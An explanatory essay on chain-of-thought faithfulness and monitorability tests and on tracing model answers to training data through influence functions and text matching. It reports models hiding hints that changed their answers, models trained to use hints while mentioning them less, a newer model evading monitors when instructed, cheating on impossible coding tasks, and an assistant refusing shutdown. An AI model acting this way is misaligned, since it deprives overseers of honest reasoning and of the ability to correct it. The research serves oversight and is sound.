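The reasons a model writes for its answer can be correct without describing how it computed that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two separate paths, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its last digit. If it explained its answer by writing "6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1", the arithmetic would be right, but the text would misdescribe how the model got 95.

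The text can also be part of the computation. A model has a fixed number of layers for each token, but it can read everything it has already written. If it can't multiply 47 by 86 in one step, it can write down 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them. Text can help in this way without describing the computation well. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses models that need the extra steps but write words that don't reflect what happens in them. In the bank's case, the model wrote the paragraph after the decision, so the paragraph can't have helped produce the decision, though it could still describe it correctly.

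The last claim is that the text helps an observer predict what the model will do, or work out what it has done. OpenAI's researchers call this monitorability, and it depends on the observer as well as the model. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of perfectly faithful reasoning in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that a model may plan a safe response and then give a harmful one, so checking whether the reasoning matches the answer requires a separate test.

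### Inserting a hint

Suppose a researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day, and it correctly picks Jupiter. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is Saturn, and the model picks Saturn. The hint presumably changed the answer, so the model's reasoning passes the test if it mentions the professor and fails if it only gives a sensible-sounding explanation, such as that Saturn is less dense and can therefore spin faster.

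Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how they swayed models with suggestions from a supposed expert, or with worked examples in which the positions of the right answers formed a pattern. The models' answers followed these cues, but their reasoning didn't mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. When training rewarded models for using hints, they learned to use them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

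Young repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of these, a hint in the text changed the model's answer to the option the hint suggested. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both the total number of parameters and the number used per token.

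| Model | Parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Main judge | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 | 37 | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 | 5.1 | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 | 32 | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 | 11 | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 | 10 | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 68.3% | 98.9% |
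| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 | 3 | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 | 9 | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 | 7 | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 32 | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | not public | not public | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Young found almost no relationship between the main judge's rates and the number of parameters used per token (R² = 0.07 on a logarithmic scale). But for the 11 models of known size, the same calculation with total parameters gives an R² of about 0.55, with larger models mentioning hints more often. These models also differ in age, training and ability, so we can't conclude that size is the cause, but there is no sign here that larger models leave out more.

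The rates are reported to one decimal place but are much less certain than that. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judges used different criteria. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave hints from a professor the second-lowest rate of the five kinds it assessed (53.9%), while the second method gave them the highest (97.3%). The second method counts any text with a phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas the main judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Text that mentions the professor but claims to have reached the answer, Saturn, independently would count under the second method but not with the main judge.

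A changed answer also doesn't prove that the hint changed it, because any extra sentence can change a close decision. One hint was a statement that the model had picked a certain option in an earlier conversation. The answer changed to that option in 650 of 5,976 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of those. If 3% of all the answers would have changed to that option anyway, the hint had no influence in about 180 of the 650 cases, and the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be around 49%.

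The kind of hint can matter more than the model. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single disclosure rate for a model is therefore not very meaningful.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words such as "professor", which appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a final answer is often too short to include much about how the model reached it. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will miss most of these influences. The bank would do better to test the reasons it gets. If the reason given is two missed payments, an employee can delete them from the application and run the model again to see whether the answer changes.

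### Cutting the reasoning short, or adding a mistake

In the other main test, researchers change the model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* on a model with 175 billion parameters. In one multiple-choice question, 30% of an invented people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, and chose that option.

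The team truncated the reasoning after a given sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model would choose 7.2% after reading only the first sentence, the rest of the reasoning made no difference to the answer. They corrupted the reasoning by changing one sentence and letting the model continue from there. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The altered text had changed the model's answer, even though the original 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

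The table shows results for four of the eight tasks. The second and third columns show the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the team cut or altered the text.

| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
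| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model's written reasoning was clearly part of the computation on the algebra problems. On the easy science questions, the model could nearly always have given the same answer without it. On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy.

The team also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not help. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model seems to have used its meaning rather than its exact phrasing.

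To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues removed all the written reasoning and counted how often the answer changed. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six tasks, it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models, which gained little or nothing from reasoning. On addition problems, answers depended less on the written reasoning when the model was larger or the sum was easier. They concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

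The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose one model can only guess among five options until it has written out its reasoning, while another already knows the answer. Removing the text will change the first model's answer about 80% of the time and never change the second's. The first will score as far more faithful, although both may write the same accurate reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions whether the measure separates faithfulness from accuracy. It also points out that the size pattern came from a single family of proprietary models. Lanham and colleagues did show that larger models in this family often needed the text less. They acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to compare the text with.

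This is compatible with the pattern in Young's data, because a large model may rely less on its written reasoning and still be more likely to mention a professor in it.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. A model computes many things in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. In their tests of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the texts failed the hint test in every setting, but many of these passed another test. For one Llama model, at least half of the failed texts that they could check contained a step that mattered, since training the model to forget that step changed its answer.

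They also found that a hint can affect an answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. The remark about Saturn might lead the model to write about Saturn's low density, and that sentence might then lead it to choose Saturn. The reasoning would be true and part of the computation, but a reader would still not learn why the model wrote about density.

They also sampled many answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% for a Gemma model but below 50% for the other two. Even a chance that high doesn't mean a single explanation is likely to mention the hint, because a model that mentions it only 13% of the time would reach 89% over 16 explanations. Someone who read one explanation from such a model would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For two less conspicuous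 kinds of hint, sampling more explanations made little difference.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a different objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model can process a hint as simple as "the answer is Saturn" without writing anything down, so there is no reason to expect its written reasoning to mention the hint. A monitor mostly needs to detect complicated behaviour, such as planning sabotage, and a model probably needs to write out its reasoning to do that.

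To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and used maths problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. One of the harder clues gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, using a prompt that encouraged them to use the clues, which they often ignored otherwise.

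In 21,272 runs the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, and METR found only three that may have been unfaithful. METR counted reasoning as faithful if the text either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. For example, if the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, a model could write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then add 7. The text would pass because it shows the steps, even though the dream is made up. When METR required the text to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The result is therefore strong evidence that models write out the hard steps, but not that they truthfully report where those steps came from.

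METR then gave OpenAI's o3 model the problems and the reasoning, but not the clues. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for clues that needed no reasoning, it detected about 99%. At these rates, if only 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, o3 would catch 99 of them but raise 376 false alarms, so about four in five alarms would be wrong. The task was also fairly easy, because a correct answer to a hard problem is suspicious when the reasoning contains no valid derivation.

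Researchers can also look inside the model for influences that its written reasoning omits. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) report that they could predict from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a language model that read the whole text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use activations at each token to find where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

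### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) sets aside whether the text describes the computation. It asks how well a monitor, usually a second language model, can tell from the text what the first model did. Its 13 tests are of three kinds:

- Some change the prompt, as the hint test does, and check whether the monitor can find signs of that change in the reasoning.
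- Some use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- Some use an outcome that reveals what happened. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes every check, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to see this in the reasoning.

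The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. Guan and colleagues chose this score over accuracy because models misbehave at different rates. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but scores 0 × 1 = 0.

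In nearly every test, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. A model was also easier to monitor when it reasoned for longer. But models that write longer reasoning aren't always easier to monitor than other models. Of Young's 12 models, OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest reasoning, with a median of 3,818 tokens, but acknowledged only 56.9% of hints. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% with a median of 951 tokens.

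OpenAI had reason to expect larger models to be harder to monitor, because they do more computation for each token they write. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly as much computation to write 100 tokens as one with 10 billion does to write 1,000, so the larger model leaves a tenth as much text to read for the same computation. To test the effect of size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose computation in the first stage of training varied by a factor of about 100, then compared them at equal scores on maths, science and programming.

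A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computation to answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax. The result fits what Lanham and colleagues found, since a model that can do more without writing has less need to write. However, OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model was far from the trend. The ability tests were also similar to the training tasks, so the tax might differ for unfamiliar work.

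Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also made it easier to monitor. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the model wrote before replying. The replies helped less, which is a bad sign for the bank because it may get only the replies.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2025 study found that reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards good answers, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time. The finding came from two training runs, and the study cautioned that much larger runs might have a different effect. Less than nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what it wrote there.

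OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. That matters for how dangerous the model is now, but it doesn't make the reasoning more informative. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and that developers need ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

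Shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, according to the technical report on Astra quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Davies and Bearman quote another finding, that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning. This weakens METR's argument as applied to newer models, because even if hard steps always appear in the text, fewer tasks are now hard enough to need written reasoning.

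Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more work before it writes each token. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the design, so we can't say how much it contributed to the drop.

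According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning was still readable and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, but its internal tests show less unfaithful reasoning in more powerful models, though they consistently show some. The companies use different tests, so we can't use these results to determine whose model is easiest to monitor.

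Davies and Bearman recommend that companies report several tests of faithfulness together, because each one detects a different problem. The hint test can reveal an influence that the written reasoning leaves out, while altering that reasoning can show whether the answer depends on it. None of the three companies they examined publishes a full set. They point to outside testing of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues as a possible way to compare companies. OpenAI has released data and code for some of its monitorability tests, but outsiders can fully repeat those tests only on models whose developers let them see the raw reasoning.

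## Tracing a generated answer to its training data

To find out where a model learned to answer as it did, we would have to identify the training texts that made the answer likely, because neither the prompt nor the model's written reasons can show this. The direct test is to delete one text, retrain the model and see whether the answer becomes less likely. This takes a separate training run for every text. C4, a collection of English web text, contains 365 million passages, so testing each one at a million dollars per run would cost $365 trillion.

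Even the exact test could mislead. If ten pages state the same fact, deleting one may change nothing, just as removing GPT-2's name-mover heads changed little because backup heads took over. Chance differences between training runs can also hide the small effect of a single text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of both problems.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

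An influence function uses only the finished model to estimate the effect of a training text. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

Suppose training has reached the point where the total loss is lowest. Adding a second copy of one text upsets this balance and moves the parameters slightly. The gradient of the loss on that text gives the direction of the push. How far the parameters move depends on how sharply the total loss curves upwards in that direction, and a matrix called the Hessian records this curvature. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of the answer's log-probability gives the change in the answer:

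change in f ≈ −(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L(z) is the loss on text z, N is the number of training texts and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Deleting the text instead of adding a copy reverses the sign.

This can work well, for example in a model whose only parameter is the number it always predicts. Training minimises half the mean squared error on 100 numbers that average 5, so the parameter is 5 and the Hessian is 1. If we add the number 9, the gradient of its loss is 5 − 9 = −4, and the formula predicts that the parameter will rise by 4/100 = 0.04. Retraining gives 509/101, a rise of 0.0396.

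The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which would fill 5.4 billion terabytes at two bytes each. The formula also needs the inverse of this matrix.

### Reaching 52 billion parameters

In a 2023 study led by Anthropic, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent, which removes every entry in the curvature matrix that links two layers. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

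For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 outputs, the full matrix would have about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ entries, while the two small ones have 1.1 billion in total. EK-FAC then adds one number per weight, about 268 million here, to correct the estimated curvature in each direction. The team reduced the computation further by considering only the MLPs and holding the attention weights fixed.

The remaining problem was the gradients of the training texts. Calculating them for the whole training set would take as much computation as training the model, and a simple search would repeat this for every answer. One remedy was to keep only the 10,000 texts that shared the most words with the prompt and answer, counting rare words more heavily. This filter takes little computation, but it discards thematically related texts that use different words.

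For most of their results, Grosse and colleagues therefore scanned at least 10 million unfiltered texts of 512 tokens each. They compressed the gradients of dozens of answers to fit in memory, then calculated each text's gradient once and compared it with all of them. The scanned texts were only a fraction of the training data, so the researchers probably missed some that mattered more than the ones they found.

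### From shared words to shared themes

The team compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Many of the answers came from an AI assistant based on a larger model. The study explains why the smaller models would give those answers a high probability, not why the assistant wrote them.

In one conversation, the assistant refused to be shut down and said it would "prefer to continue existing". For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short phrases with the conversation but were otherwise barely related to it. One was about an Israeli governing coalition that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer seems lonely and asks its crew to stay. Another described a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert.

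The table gives more examples, with the estimated influence of each text in brackets.

| Answer | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | Comment on parody with the phrase "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | Article on designing goals for AI agents (0.126) |
| Adds up how many clips a girl sold | Court document about elevator clips (0.411) | Worked example on average numbers of friends (0.081) |
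| Jokes that Justin Bieber runs Canada | Post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions (2.570) | Satire about Brexit (0.096) |
| Says that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation | Economics notes that name the index (0.122) | Economics quiz that names the index (0.055) |

Grosse and colleagues chose these examples, and for the clips question they passed over some higher-ranked texts, so the examples may not be typical. The translation experiment is less open to that objection. They took the ten English texts that most influenced an English conversation and measured how much the same texts influenced Korean and Turkish versions of it. That influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size, which shared words can hardly explain.

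The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of answer. For simple facts, such as the one about inflation, the influential texts often contained the answer even for the smallest model. For famous quotations, the most influential texts contained the quotation itself at every model size. The method can therefore detect copying, but the team found no clear case of it in the assistant's ordinary answers.

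Even the largest model was sensitive to word order. A training text that mentioned the first president of the United States and then named George Washington made "George Washington" a more likely completion, but a text that gave the name first had almost no influence. Grosse and colleagues warn that this may be a limitation of influence functions, which only estimate small changes around the finished model. They add that full training might still teach a model to generalise across word orders.

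### Many texts, each with little weight

An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the text would multiply the answer's probability by e, or about 2.7. The parody comment would almost double the probability of the small model's answer, while the article on AI agents would raise the probability of the large model's answer by 13%. In the 52-billion-parameter model, influences above 0.1 were rare, and no text had an influence above 1 on any of the eight answers in the team's main analysis.

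A rough calculation shows how many training texts might account for an answer. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.5. A model that guessed uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens would give each a probability of 0.00002. The two log-probabilities for the whole answer differ by about 506, so if influences added up, it would take more than 5,000 texts with an influence of 0.1 each to account for the difference.

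In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. In a scan of 10 million texts, the top 1% would be 100,000 texts, and the remaining texts would still account for at least half of the positive influence in most cases.

We can sometimes trace a small model's answer to a source, even if that source contributed only a phrase. But deleting the most influential text from a large model's training data would usually change its answers little. For example, removing the article on AI agents would lower the answer's probability by about 12%. A useful explanation therefore has to describe groups of texts, such as "stories about machines that want to survive", and someone has to decide what the texts in each group have in common.

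That judgement can be wrong. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant's refusal to be shut down was probably imitation, because the influential texts described similar behaviour rather than complex plans. But they acknowledge that if the model had learned to plan, the influence might be spread over so many texts that none would stand out.

### Word-for-word matches

Searching the training data for the words of the answer takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, does this for trillions of training tokens. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes how the system works. The system uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the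 part of the list left to search, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer. The search doesn't use the model's parameters, so it would return the same documents if a person had written the same answer. A common phrase may occur in thousands of texts, and the model could have learned it from any or all of them.

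A missing match doesn't prove that the answer is original either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking* tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Every new name breaks a match, so OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens but much worse than the paper's own method on fragments longer than 15. Steerling-8B instead retrieves training texts similar to its output. This can find paraphrases, but similarity doesn't show that a text caused the output.

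*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The judgements had little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision is much shorter than the reasoning, which may explain most of the difference. We also can't tell from matches in the reasoning which texts led the model to its decision.

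### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

A text can support an answer without having much influence on it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference between support and influence. The researchers trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, then looked for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in.

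TrackStar compares the gradient of each training text with the gradient of the answer. It compresses every gradient to 65,536 numbers, so it has to process the training texts only once and can reuse the results for any question. The compressed gradients for the C4 dataset took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also scales all gradients to the same magnitude, because otherwise long, irrelevant texts with large gradients tend to rank highest.

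The team checked whether any of a method's top ten texts stated the fact. They also trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on each of those texts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 84.5% | 0.83 |
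| Gecko, which compares text embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that a person could cite, but the texts TrackStar found had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while the ones TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90 points.

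The model learned to make plausible guesses from many of the influential texts. It correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", but the most influential text was about a different Alemayehu, who teaches in California. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from the name. When the answer was a writer's native language, Dutch, the most influential text said he was born in Amsterdam. Other influential texts were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

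TrackStar's top texts stated the fact more often for larger models and later in training. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on texts that contain the fact. This fits what Grosse and colleagues found, because the text closest in meaning to a factual question is usually one that states the answer. But even at 8 billion parameters, TrackStar's top texts and the texts that state the fact did not fully match. Part of the trend might arise because the larger models answered more questions correctly, from 16.3% of the full set for the smallest model to 32.4% for the largest.

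The extra training step is a practical substitute for retraining, but it measures something different. A model that learned a common fact early in training may gain little from another text that states it, even if the model would not know the fact without such texts. The test also favours methods based on gradients, since a training step follows the gradient, but a simpler gradient method without TrackStar's scaling and curvature correction still raised the probability by only 0.04 points.

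### Checking the estimates by retraining

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit a text better while keeping its parameters and outputs close to what they were, rather than against retraining. They did this on models of up to 810 million parameters, and left open how well the result represents real training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting the texts.

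*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a direct check on influence scores, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and test whether the influence scores predict how its outputs change. This takes a lot of computing even with small models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) checked the accuracy of EK-FAC on a model with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLPs and attention heads, roughly one thirty-thousandth the size of the largest model Grosse and colleagues studied. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study grammar, the retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours, or almost eight months on a single GPU.

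Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models to test whether attribution methods find the texts a model learned from. For example, they trained one model on data that included sentences with words such as "himself" and another on the same data without those sentences. If only the model trained on those sentences prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it must have learned the rule from them, and a good method should rank them highly. They tested three methods, including TrackStar and a version of EK-FAC without the final correction, on four grammatical patterns and a set of facts.

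On average, the influential texts were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact being traced. A sentence can score highly because it shares something else with the example, such as the word "boy". To reduce this problem, the team also subtracted each text's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. The result depends on the explanation target, as it does with explanations based on the prompt. The models were no larger than GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and others of larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which texts supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

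*MAGIC* (2025) gives more accurate estimates. It calculates how a small change in each text's weight would have carried through every step of the training run, rather than assuming that training has settled at its lowest loss. It reports that its predictions are nearly exact. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation predicts the effect of removing any group of texts, but it takes about as much computation as training the model and covers only one answer. That is far less computation than 365 million training runs, but still far too much for routine use on a large model.

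*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes another way to avoid retraining the model for every training text. The method makes two versions of the model by optimising it in opposite directions for the answer, then ranks training texts by how much their loss differs between the two versions.

The choice of method could matter a great deal if people use these scores to decide who gets paid for training data, an application that Sindlinger and colleagues mention. A publisher could point to word-for-word matches, the developer could reply that each of the publisher's articles had almost no influence on the answer, and both could be right. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim and ignore the others.
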